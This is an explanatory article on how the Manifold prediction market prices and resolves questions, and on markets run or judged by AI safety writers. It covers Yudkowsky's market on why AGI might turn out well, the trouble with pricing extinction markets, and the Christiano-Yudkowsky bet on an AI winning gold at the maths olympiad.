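# AI Safety Writers on Manifold Markets: Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz, Alexander and the Meaning of Their Odds

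## How does a Manifold market work, and which AI safety writers have used it?

Manifold is a website where anyone can write a question about the future and other people bet on the answer in play money. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021. Its questions range from elections and sport to whether a particular user will finish *War and Peace*, and many are about artificial intelligence. Several well-known writers on the dangers of AI use the site. They have opened markets, decided their outcomes, been the subject of other people's markets, and quoted the odds in arguments. How much those odds are worth depends on how the site sets prices and who decides the outcome of each market.

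### Prices as probabilities

A prediction market sells shares in an outcome. A YES share pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO share does the reverse. In an example from Manifold's FAQ, someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects a YES share to pay 0.60 on average, so buying one at 0.50 brings an expected profit of 0.10. Buying YES shares pushes the price up, and people who think it has gone too high push it back down by buying NO. Once the price stops at 0.60, no one who disagrees with it still wants to bet, so it makes sense to read the price as a 60% probability.

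A market's price is only roughly a probability, because it weights opinions by the size of the stake and traders correct an error only when the gain justifies tying up their funds. Even so, Manifold's prices are roughly calibrated, so things priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The Forecasting newsletter (2025) described the site that way in June, though it acknowledged that real-money exchanges tend to be more accurate on questions that both carry.

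Older prediction markets left the choice of questions to their staff. In *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, the post that launched the site, James Grugett repeated a complaint by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had compared this to a Twitter where you had to email the boss for permission to tweet. On Manifold, anyone can write a question. The person who writes it, the market creator, normally also decides the outcome, which the site calls resolving the market, and may use personal judgment. The FAQ gives the example "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?", which no outside referee could settle.

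Manifold users bet with mana (Ṁ). New users start with Ṁ1,000 for free and can buy more, but they can't turn mana back into cash. People play for reputation and the pleasure of being right in public. People have long argued about whether that is enough to produce good forecasts. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, says it is false that prediction markets need real money, and cites an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago. He has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years.

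### One trade

A buyer on an ordinary exchange needs a seller. Manifold will first match a bet against any standing offers from other users, but if there are none, a program known as an automated market maker takes the other side. It trades out of a pool of shares, which the creator's fee pays for. In the simplest case the pool holds 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares, and the probability is

NO / (YES + NO) = 100 / 200 = 50%.

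Now a trader spends Ṁ50 on YES.

1. The market maker turns the Ṁ50 into 50 YES shares and 50 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 150 of each. It can always do this safely, because one YES and one NO share together pay exactly Ṁ1 whatever happens. (The comments in Docs.rs' *Prediction market library*, an outside programmer's version of the algorithm, spell out the step.)
2. It then gives the trader YES shares until the product of the two piles is back where it started, at 100 × 100 = 10,000. With 150 NO shares in the pool, that leaves 10,000 / 150, or about 67 YES shares. The trader walks off with the other 83.
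3. The new probability is 150 / (67 + 150), or about 69%.

The trader has paid about Ṁ0.60 a share, between the old price and the new one. If the answer is YES, the 83 shares pay Ṁ83, a profit of Ṁ33. If it is NO, the trader loses the Ṁ50.

Under the product rule, a very small bet of size *d* buys about *d* × (1 + YES/NO) shares, so the price per share is about NO / (YES + NO), which is the displayed probability. *Designing Prediction Markets* works in the other direction, deriving the constant product from the requirement that price equal probability. Manifold's own formula is slightly more general. It keeps YES^p × NO^(1−p) constant, where p is the opening probability chosen by the market's creator. Setting p to one half gives the example above. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, yes-or-no markets have worked this way since March 2022, and one benefit is that a bettor's payout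 is fixed at the moment of purchase.

That Ṁ50 bet, a twentieth of what a new account gets for free, moved the price by 19 percentage points. In a pool of 1,000 and 1,000, it would have moved the price from 50% to a little over 52%. The mana available to trade against is the market's liquidity, and when liquidity is low, a single trader can set the price. In the small pool, Ṁ895 would drive the probability to 99%, so a newcomer could do it on the first day and have mana left over. This would usually be a foolish bet, since anyone who noticed could buy NO shares for next to nothing, but the price is corrected only if somebody notices. Rasooly and Rozzi, in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, planned an experiment to test this by placing random bets on Manifold and seeing whether other traders would undo them. A price from a market with thousands of traders therefore deserves much more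 weight than the same price from a market with ten.

### Who settles it

At first, users could not appeal to the site against a creator's decision. In an early FAQ, Manifold said that "nothing" would happen if a creator resolved a market incorrectly or never resolved it. It advised users who didn't trust a creator to judge fairly to stay out of that creator's markets.

Moderators can now intervene under Manifold's undated rules for them. They may resolve a market whose answer is obvious if the creator has been inactive for two weeks, or is active but ignores a message for a day. If the criteria are unclear and the creator doesn't respond, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation, or they cancel the market. They may also overturn a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong. They may not overturn one that leaves room for interpretation and is defensible, "even if poorly". In that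 case they can comment, but the creator makes the final decision. A creator who stands to gain a lot from an ambiguous call gets the benefit of the doubt the first time, with a warning, unless the fraud is very obvious.

These rules make sense for a site full of small personal questions, but they give the creator most of the power over a question about advanced AI, where almost any verdict leaves room for interpretation.

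Cancelling a market means resolving it N/A. Traders get their stakes back, and anyone who sold shares at a profit has to return it, which can push their account below zero. Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Manifold was going to ban N/A resolutions. According to the current FAQ, only moderators and staff can resolve a market N/A, and creators should not write questions that depend on it. This is awkward for conditional markets, which are bets on what will be true if some other event happens and need to be cancelled if it doesn't.

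### Bets that take years

Many AI questions won't resolve for years, which distorts their prices. Suppose a market is at 10% and closes in ten years, and a trader knows the event won't happen. A NO share costs about Ṁ0.90 and pays Ṁ1 a decade later, a return of roughly 1% a year. Almost any short-term market offers a better return, so the price may stay at 10% even if nobody believes the event is that likely.

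To remedy this, Manifold lends traders mana against the bets they already hold. Every user can claim a free loan each day, worth 1% to 3% of the value of their positions, and the site takes repayment when a position pays out or the trader sells it. So a trader gets much of the mana back long before the market resolves. A free user's total loans cannot exceed their own net holdings, and their loans on any one market cannot exceed 5% of those holdings. Paying members can also borrow on demand at 0.03% a day, about 11% a year.

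Manifold keeps changing its loan terms. A frequent trader who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as "Manifold user" wrote that the site stopped lending when it changed its business model in 2024. Loans came back, went away again, and returned in January with Manifold's *New financial system* (2026). In the comments under that announcement, one trader said that without free loans they had raised their minimum expected gain from 1.8% to 4%, and had no mana to put into a three-year market that promised more than 5%. This is one person's account, but in general, mistakes in long-running prices last longer when loans are tight.

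Questions about extinction are at the greatest disadvantage because they don't qualify for loans. Only ranked markets, those that count towards the site's leagues, qualify, and Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* leaves unranked any question that can never resolve. Its example is whether AI will kill all humans, since nobody would be alive to collect on a YES.

Lending has also given at least one user a motive to tamper with a market's resolution. According to the Forecasting newsletter, he borrowed heavily from other users and from the site, then lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and finally the Canadian Conservatives. He tried to get the Canadian election market resolved wrongly so that he could repay his debts before anyone reacted, but he failed and ended up about five million mana in debt.

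### Cash prizes, and the site in late 2026

Some of this betting was for money from September 2024 to 28 March 2025, according to *Manifold (prediction market)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The scheme relied on American sweepstakes law: a company sells points, adds sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, and redeems the tokens for cash. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* explains that selected questions got a second version in "sweepcash", on the same page as the mana version but with its own trades. A saved page from those months may therefore show two different prices for one question.

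Stephen Grugett, Manifold's chief executive, told investors why the company was ending its cash markets. Fewer people had used them than he hoped, the second currency confused everyone, and looser federal regulation had helped better-placed rivals such as Kalshi. He also said that Manifold meant to become the leading platform for AI forecasting, and that a significant fraction of its active users came from firms including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He had reason to make the users sound impressive to investors, but if he was right, some of the people setting the odds on AI questions work at the companies the questions are about.

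Osieczanek wrote in *Manifold Markets Review* in November 2026 that Manifold runs only on play money, called mana, which users can take out only by donating it to an approved charity. Some kind of prize may remain, since *Markets by Lee Bousfield*, a page on the prediction-market tracking site Accrue, includes a question on whether there will be a second "Manifold Prize Drawing" in 2026. Real-money trading on AI has moved to a separate exchange, MNX, which Grugett founded with Ian Phillips, according to Digital Today.

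### The people

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for some twenty years that an AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. On Manifold, he opened a well-known market on why artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do) might turn out well, and as its creator, he is responsible for resolving it. Other markets by him are harder to document than markets about him. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is about whether he would then admit he was wrong, and it resolves N/A if every human dies within two years of the automation. Under Manifold's *Will Eliezer Yudkowsky ever win a Nobel Prize?*, a comment that appears to be his complains that OpenAI's "robot" had bet against him. Another 54 people traded on whether he would come to Manifest 2023, the site's forecasting conference,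 which he could have settled himself by buying a ticket. Accrue's *Markets by Manifest Conference* lists that question as resolved at 100%.

Scott Alexander has the fullest record as a market creator. Accrue's *Markets by Scott Alexander* lists 39 of his markets, ten of which are about AI in or by 2028. The biggest, on whether an AI will be able to make a whole high-quality film from a prompt, had drawn 4,463 traders. Eleven others are about how many likes one of his blog posts or book reviews would get, and most of those drew fewer than sixty traders. He has also written about Manifold, and when he announced its opening in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 211*, he noted that it had received a grant from his own programme.

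Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic, writes long, frequent roundups of AI news and often cites market odds in them. There is less of a record of him creating markets. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted as Zvi, he said he had opened six, one for each winning essay in an AI contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Each market was on whether he would later consider reviewing that essay a good use of his time. He then reviewed one "on advice of Manifold", so he had written the question, acted on the price, and was the only person who could judge the answer. Manifold's *For rat-adjacent creators*, a sales pitch inviting the essayist Gwern to join a paid creator programme, names both Mowshowitz and Alexander as writers who had used the site to connect with their readers, but doesn't list their markets.

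Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback. In 2025 he served as a judge for a Manifold market, working out detailed criteria for deciding whether an AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for secondary school pupils. Manifold co-founder Austin Chen had created the market, basing it on forecasts by Christiano and Yudkowsky. Chen left the company in 2024 to work on its charitable offshoot, Manifund.

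## What does Yudkowsky's market on a good AGI outcome measure?

Yudkowsky's best-known market is Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* Traders suppose that AGI turns out well and bet on the explanation, rather than on whether it will turn out well.

Yudkowsky took the idea from Isaac King, another Manifold user, who had opened a market on why humanity might survive AGI. According to a commenter on Manifold, King's rule was to pick the option closest to "the explanation of why we didn't all die", or a mix if several reasons had mattered. Yudkowsky wrote new answers and set a much higher bar. He counts an outcome as "okay" only if it achieves at least 20% of the best attainable value and existing humans don't suffer death or any other awful fate. He defines the best attainable value as what would follow if an AI correctly carried out humanity's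 "coherent extrapolated volition", his name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Much of that value would lie in what becomes of other galaxies, so a future in which everyone alive today lives happily on Earth for ever might not qualify. The market closes in 2200.

### The leading answers

Yudkowsky wrote fifteen main answers, lettered A to O, and another answer covers "something wonderful" that none of them describes well. In a snapshot taken no later than 23 February 2026, 593 people had traded Ṁ370,000 on the market, and J led at 19%. In J, alignment, the work of getting an AI to want what its makers intend, "just works". Developers train an AI on human data and use human feedback to make it unfailingly nice and generous to weaker beings, and this is enough to align it.

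Answer I was close behind at 18%. In this scenario, AI improves so gradually that the lessons of each stage are still good enough to make the next one safe. "Something wonderful" was at 16%. Answers C and M were each at 9%. In C, ordinary alignment methods work the first time it really matters because the problem is easier than Yudkowsky predicts. In M, people get AI to do their "alignment homework".

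Traders gave lower odds to answers in which humanity deliberately holds back. B, an enormous effort that delays AI until researchers have solved alignment, was at 6%. A, a worldwide agreement to wait until people have found some way to enhance themselves, was at 3%. So the traders think a good outcome is much more likely to come about because the problem was manageable than because humanity held back.

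A trader could accept every price in the market and still expect to die, because the prices of the answers add up to about 100% however likely an okay outcome is. Yudkowsky and an optimist could therefore agree on all of them. Answer J, for example, stood at 17% in the autumn of 2025. If an okay outcome has a 10% chance, the overall chance of J's story coming true is 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.7%. If an okay outcome has a 50% chance, it is 8.5%.

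### Fifteen ways to be wrong

Yudkowsky warns in the rules about a related mistake. People give a possibility more probability when they are asked to rate many sub-cases of it separately. A reader who would have put "things turn out okay" at 10% might give each of his fifteen stories 3% and end up at 45%. He calls this the counterpart of the Multiple Stage Fallacy, in which someone makes an outcome look improbable by listing all the steps it supposedly requires. (Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%.) He argues that a happy ending doesn't become more likely just because a "famed fiction writer" can think up fifteen of them.

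One trader replied that there are even more routes to an okay outcome than the market lists, and that Yudkowsky's arguments for doom don't affect what will happen any more than the list does. The market also includes a joke answer, which is that the length of the list itself makes an okay outcome more likely. That answer was at 1.3% in November 2025, and someone had bet Ṁ50 against it.

Unpacking can't raise the total in this market, which is fixed, but it can still affect how traders divide it. One trader was puzzled that some fairly plausible answers had fallen below 0.5%, when an even split would give each about 6%. That 6% depends only on how finely Yudkowsky happened to divide the possibilities. If he had merged C, J and M, which all make alignment fairly easy, an even split would have given them far less in total.

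### How easily the prices move

Stored copies of the page, put in order by the number of traders, show how firm the prices are.

| Copy | Date of price | J | I | Something wonderful | C | M | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 559 traders | July to November 2025 | 17% | 8% | 8% | 15% | 13% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Manifold, 582 traders | by 24 November 2025 | 17% | 7% | 9% | 13% | 7% | 11% | 1.5% |
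| Manifold, 585 traders | by 15 December 2025 | 18% | 5% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 1% | 33% |
| Manifold, 593 traders | by 23 February 2026 | 19% | 18% | 16% | 9% | 9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

J hardly moved. In E, nobody manages to align the AGI, but its strange motivations happen to produce a universe full of cheerful conscious life and leave existing humans unharmed. E went from 1.5% to 33% and back to 1.3% while eleven people joined the market. It is hard to think of any AI news that would justify both moves. D, in which early AGIs work honestly with humans because they can't align their own successors either, had a similar but smaller spike.

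The likely explanation is thin trading in the individual answers. One commenter saw in the site's interface that Ṁ3 would raise an answer from 0% to 10%, even though the commenter estimated that the whole market held about Ṁ150,000. Early on, traders also had trouble pushing an answer down, because they could sell only what they had already bought. To bet against an answer, they had to buy all the others. Manifold's duplicate of the market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, was for people who wanted to bet against single answers.

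Some traders also bet for reasons that have little to do with profit. Answer K, in which somebody discovers a new kind of AI that is much easier to align, once rose to 80%. When someone asked why, another user explained that "krantz has strong beliefs about it". Krantz wrote that he bet mainly to convey information to intelligent people who influence research. He also admitted that he might lose on a technicality, because the project he hoped to build wasn't really AI.

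Another trader complained that K was far too high, "but it's a keynesian beauty contest". The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by guessing which faces the other readers will pick. The comparison fits this market because it closes in 2200. Unless it resolves early, traders who want a profit this century have to sell to someone else, so what others will pay matters more to them than which answer is correct.

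### The argument over "okay"

When Yudkowsky posted the market on the forum LessWrong in 2023, one commenter asked why 20% of the best possible future was okay and 0.00002% was not. Even the tiny share might feel wonderful to the people living in it, for instance if an AI took most of the galaxy but provided for its human makers. Another commenter found it "fairly disingenuous" to warn that AI will almost certainly end badly while counting hundreds of galaxies full of humans as a bad ending. But anyone who values the future in proportion to its size must think 20% is a million times better than 0.00002%. Yudkowsky called his threshold "arbitrary and personal". Given how bad things looked, he would readily accept anything over about 20%, but much below that he would keep looking for something better.

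The commenters who objected have a point, because a casual reader will take "okay" to mean "we live", and the rules exclude many futures in which we do. The threshold also changes which answers make sense. Answer L, for example, is that present civilisation collapses and a wiser one builds AGI later. Yudkowsky made an exception so that L could count even if many people now alive die, but one trader still thought it hopeless, because waiting for a second civilisation would put too much of the universe out of reach.

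Other complaints were about the list of answers, several of which could easily be true together, even among the leading ones. If AI progressed gradually while also doing much of the alignment research, there would be a case for both I and M. Only O, in which early AI makes civilisation saner and better at coordinating, comes with a note that it might be true alongside others. King had allowed for a mix of answers, but Yudkowsky's rules don't mention one.

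One commenter pointed out that the list lacked the answer an outsider would probably give first. In that answer, nobody completely solves alignment, but it doesn't matter much because AGI turns out to be no more dramatic than the internet. The closest option was G, in which nothing can become so much smarter than humanity that it no longer needs human cooperation. It was among the lowest-priced options, which the commenter suspected was because the market attracts people who already have strong opinions about AI risk. That seems likely, but the 20% threshold may also be a reason. If AGI is only as important as the internet, it isn't obvious that humanity gets a fifth of everything it could have had.

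Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, found the answers "long, dense, and partly overlapping" and gave them tags such as "alignment relatively easy". Another commenter added up the prices by tag, leaving out the catch-all answer. Answers in which alignment is relatively easy totaled 49.3%, and those in which nobody slows or stops AI development totaled 54.5%.

The odds were different when traders bet on the tags directly. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*, a spin-off with 25 traders, "Brakes hit" was at 52% and "Brakes not hit" at 28%. These prices come from a different date and a very small group, so they don't refute the commenter's totals. But they suggest that the apparent vote against slowing down depended partly on how Yudkowsky had divided up his stories.

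### "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz"

Manifold itself manages and resolves a version of Yudkowsky's question with answers written by users, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. In a copy with 349 traders and Ṁ170,000 traded, the leading answer was "We create a truth economy", at 15%, with a link to one of Krantz's markets. "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" was second, at 14%. The third answer, at 12%, was that Yudkowsky is working on the wrong problem with the wrong methods, and that his mistakes have fortunately "failed to cancel out".

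So 29% of the market on how humanity gets through the arrival of AGI was on one user's project. Krantz has described it as a collective intelligence that would compare people's recorded reasons and find the argument most likely to settle a disagreement between them. A few enthusiasts probably bought the shares, and nobody thought it worthwhile to bet against them when the payout might be more than 170 years away. It is much less likely that hundreds of traders looked into the project and were impressed.

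The same page links to a market on whether Yudkowsky's original question will resolve N/A, which stood at 29%. N/A would make more sense if people survive but fall short of the 20%, or if nobody can agree on what happened. The 29% is therefore not the full chance of an outcome that isn't okay, because it leaves out the case where AI kills everyone and nobody is left to cancel the question.

### Betting on extinction

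A trader doubted the prices in Yudkowsky's market, arguing that "you can't collect if you're dead". That isn't much of a problem in this market, because every answer pays only if things go well. Someone choosing between answers J and M can ignore the worlds in which they are dead, because neither answer pays out there.

Markets on extinction itself have a serious problem, because nobody can collect on a correct YES bet. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030, and the market is at 10%. YES shares look half price, but they are worth nothing to the trader if held to the end, because either everyone is dead or the shares resolve to zero. A NO share bought at Ṁ0.90 pays Ṁ1 in every world where anyone is left to collect. Traders who care about their winnings will therefore sell YES and buy NO, which pushes the price below the probability they believe.

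The long wait has the opposite effect and can keep a price too high, as in other slow markets. Scrooge McDuck mentions both effects in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* and concludes that these markets "trade more like opinion polls". Real money wouldn't help. A Manifold user pointed out that the incentives fail on any platform for the same reason.

Yudkowsky tried to avoid the problem with a market on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, which is to resolve N/A in 2027, before anyone knows the answer. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post comparing forecasts, explains the idea. Someone who expects other people to become more worried can buy YES and sell once the price rises, before any disaster happens. The N/A resolution will undo those trades, so the trader gains only a larger balance to use until then. At best, the price is a forecast of how worried traders will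 be in 2027.

In that comparison, Yudkowsky's market stood at 13%, and a similar one by Martin Randall, without the early cancellation, stood at 5%. One would expect this gap if the inability to collect pushes prices down, but it could also arise because people who agree with Yudkowsky are more likely to find his market. The post doesn't establish which explanation is right. A user called Metastable was probably referring to Yudkowsky's market when writing on 27 September 2023 that "Eliezer's AI doom market" was at 21%. Metastable opened a market on whether it would be higher in the third quarter of 2026. Accrue's *Markets by Metastable* lists that second market at 12%, with 21 traders.

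More such markets appeared in 2026, when Ihor Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* invited LessWrong readers to trade on a series of them. The most active was on how AI would kill everyone if it did, and traders put a slow squeeze on resources ahead of an engineered pandemic. A reader replied that many of these markets are in effect "mana-weighted polls", since their traders can't benefit from being right. Kendiukhov had already acknowledged that many of them weren't liquid. One market in the series, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, had nine traders and Ṁ496 traded. Anthropic was at 55% and OpenAI at 48%, and the listed answers added up to 365%, which is too high even if two or three organizations could be primarily responsible.

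The market is in effect a poll weighted by mana, but a large change in it may still be worth knowing about. *Probability of AI caused disaster* gives the example of a treaty. If the market probability of catastrophe falls when governments sign it, traders think the treaty will help. But such a site is better used to ask about events that would leave traders alive to collect their winnings. Kendiukhov's series includes markets on an international moratorium on AGI development and a military operation to slow AI down. Scrooge McDuck opened markets on whether AI disasters of different sizes would happen before 2029, on the theory that the frequency of smaller disasters is evidence about the likelihood of larger ones.

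These markets had few traders when the post compared them, and their odds were inconsistent as a result. A disaster killing at least 10,000 people was at 56% and one killing at least 1,000 was at 55%, even though any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Odds on smaller disasters are also a limited guide to the views of someone like Yudkowsky. Under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a comment that appears to be his points out that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The market covers only the narrower case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still settles bets.

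### Paying the pessimist first

A simple way to bet on the end of the world is to pay the pessimist in advance. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether unaligned AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. If biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth by then, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

Doubling in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to pay back his mortgage either if the world ended. He granted that it might be useful for two prominent people to put their predictions on record.

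Sumner is right that the bet is a loan, but its terms still contain some information about extinction. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2% above inflation, the $100 would have cost him about $129 in 2030. Promising $200 instead makes financial sense only if he thinks there is at least a 35% chance he'll never have to pay. If his alternative was a loan at 5.5%, the bet makes sense at any probability of doom above zero. Inferring his belief from the bet therefore requires knowing his other options and how likely he is to pay up. One commenter thought the main uncertainty was whether both men would remember the bet.

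Yudkowsky didn't want people to read much into his bet with Caplan. He said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. He wanted to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival. He conceded that people might still draw conclusions from the favour he chose to ask, since his gut feeling was that the world still existing in 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

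## What happens when the people in a dispute also judge the market?

The market that Christiano helped to judge grew out of an argument with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance. In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, published as a transcript, Christiano compared AI to computers, aeroplanes and solar panels. Inventions like these start out too weak to matter much, and by the time they do matter, a large industry is improving them at a fairly predictable rate. Yudkowsky expected something more like a threshold. Someone with 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium doesn't get even 10% of the effect, because the bacterium can't reproduce yet. He thought AI would likewise have little effect on the world economy until it was capable enough to bypass it.

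People usually call Christiano's view "slow takeoff", which is confusing because he describes it as AI having a larger impact sooner, meaning sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2021) called this phrasing disingenuous because people who hold the view generally expect the big changes to come later, counting from today.

Christiano wanted a prediction that he and Yudkowsky could check before the end of the world, but they had trouble finding one. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was nearly over. They settled on a prediction about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) instead.

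### The forecast

IMO contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems worth seven points each. The score needed for gold varies from year to year. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold. Christiano emailed him and then treated that as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem.

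Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his opinions. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take it as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. But he thought it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

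The stakes were "epistemic credit", measured in bits. To score the two men, take the probability each gave to what actually happened, divide one by the other, and take the logarithm to base 2:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If no AI does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

One bit means the winner gave the outcome twice the probability the loser did. Austin Chen checked the arithmetic in mana. Suppose both men start with Ṁ1,000 and Christiano stakes Ṁ333 against Yudkowsky's Ṁ37. Yudkowsky ends up with about twice as much as Christiano if there is a gold medal. Otherwise, Christiano ends up only about 8% ahead.

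When Yudkowsky and Christiano made their forecasts, neither could expect to gain much, because they didn't disagree much about the IMO compared with takeoff. Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.05 bits at his own probability of 16%, and Christiano's was 0.04 bits at his 8%. By July 2024 the market price was 69%, and at that price Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13, or about 0.65 bits.

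Christiano at first wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold. A commenter thought 1.05 times would be more reasonable, given that neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the passage to a footnote.

### Four arguments about the rules

Chen then opened Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve YES "if either Eliezer or Paul acknowledge that an AI has succeeded". Chen therefore didn't have to write detailed criteria, but traders had to predict what the two would eventually say, and there were at least four things to argue about.

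The first difference was over whether the AI had to be released. Christiano had borrowed his conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that wins gold, which required developers to make the AI open source before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this a foolish obstacle that could hide a real success, and restated his forecast as the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". That removed the release condition but also changed the deadline, since Christiano still meant an AI built before the contest. Chen explained on Manifold that he would let the two men confer, but that if they still disagreed, an acknowledgement from one of them would be enough for YES. The market would therefore probably resolve by the looser definition, provided the man who held it acknowledged that it had been met.

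Time limits became an issue in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of that year's six IMO problems, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into formal mathematical language by hand, and DeepMind said the systems took up to three days on some of them (quoted in Willison, 2025). The creator of Manifold's *What years will AI win IMO bronze* had to decide by himself whether this counted. He chose NO because he thought a human contestant given three days would have an unfair advantage. He also noticed that DeepMind's staff spoke of "silver-level performance" and never of winning a medal.

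The translation also raised the question of whether an AI should have to read and write ordinary mathematical prose. A formal statement can reveal information about the answer. In 2024, the formal version of problem 6 already contained the answer. AlphaProof had found it by generating several hundred candidates and eliminating the wrong ones, but some readers thought it had been given as a hint.

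The longest argument was about whether a gold score on the 2024 problems could count. In early 2025 a trader called Adam K wanted somebody to try OpenAI's new model o3-mini on the 2024 paper. He argued that if OpenAI could confirm the model had never seen those problems, a gold score would show that the capability existed, and he saw no reason to wait for July. Eric Neyman, who bought Ṁ10,000 of NO during the exchange, thought this was plainly wrong because nobody had built o3-mini before the 2024 contest. He couldn't see any reading of the question that would make it a YES if a model passed the 2024 test and then no AI won gold in 2025.

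Christiano said in the Manifold thread that at this point he would judge "based only on the 2025 IMO". He expected Yudkowsky to agree. His one-paragraph answer settled the question for both traders, which probably no other judge could have done. But another trader worried about a different kind of answer in Manifold's comments, in which one of the men claimed success "in spirit" while admitting that he had lost on the wording.

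When a trader asked how likely he was to rule on edge cases, Yudkowsky replied on Manifold that the debate had been fairly noticeable, so he expected the two debaters to work out how it had settled. He hoped they would also write that up in enough detail to resolve the market.

### Christiano's full ruling

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted the detailed criteria on Manifold. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough problems for gold, with no partial credit. The AI could work in formal or ordinary language. Humans could translate the questions for it, as long as the translation wouldn't help a human contestant. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. If a company had a system that used a lot of compute and wouldn't disclose the running time, he would assume it had taken longer.

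Several conditions were meant to stop a company from trying many times and reporting only its best result. It had to choose its software and settings before seeing the problems. It could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches within one attempt, but it couldn't pick its result from a hundred full attempts. He was less strict about grading and would accept a company's own marks if they looked defensible.

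Christiano also considered Yudkowsky's different deadline. He wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory because an AI solved the 2025 paper later that year, but he thought it "not crazy", and the market would probably resolve YES. He would have raised his forecast to about 10% for that version.

This was a generous ruling from someone with a stake in the other side, and he made it before he knew the result. But it came more than three years after the market opened, so traders who bet in 2022 had been guessing at most of these conditions.

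### From 58% to YES

The probability on Chen's market was far higher than either Yudkowsky's or Christiano's. Soon after it opened, a commenter under Christiano's post said they had bet it down from 58% to 40% because the bet seemed "a steal on the merits", even though the mana would be stuck for years. By the scoring rule above, a forecaster who stayed at 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits, more than Yudkowsky's margin over Christiano.

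After the silver in July 2024, the price was around 70%. It reached about 85% early in 2025, helped by OpenAI's new reasoning models, but had fallen to 45% just before the contest, with 2,900 traders and Ṁ5 million traded. Traders had some reason to lose confidence. The leading language models had scored under 5% in tests on the 2025 American olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO, though a newer Google model soon did better. DeepMind had announced nothing further about AlphaProof. Even Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's IMO work, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he had once thought a 2025 gold "really unlikely".

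Wei announced the gold himself on 19 July 2025. An experimental OpenAI language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. According to his statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists hired to grade the proofs had to agree on each score. Google DeepMind followed on 21 July with the same score on the same five problems, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Its result mattered for the market because the IMO's coordinators had graded it. Either AI would have missed gold if it had lost a single point, and some readers suspected that independent graders would have been harsher on OpenAI.

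The price jumped to 93% on OpenAI's news. The market then resolved YES "with Paul confirming", as a commenter wrote under Christiano's post. One acknowledgement was enough, so Yudkowsky didn't have to rule. Chen's rule would also have let Yudkowsky declare his own victory, but traders on the losing side might well have objected. They had much less reason to dispute a concession from Christiano, who had put the chance at 8%.

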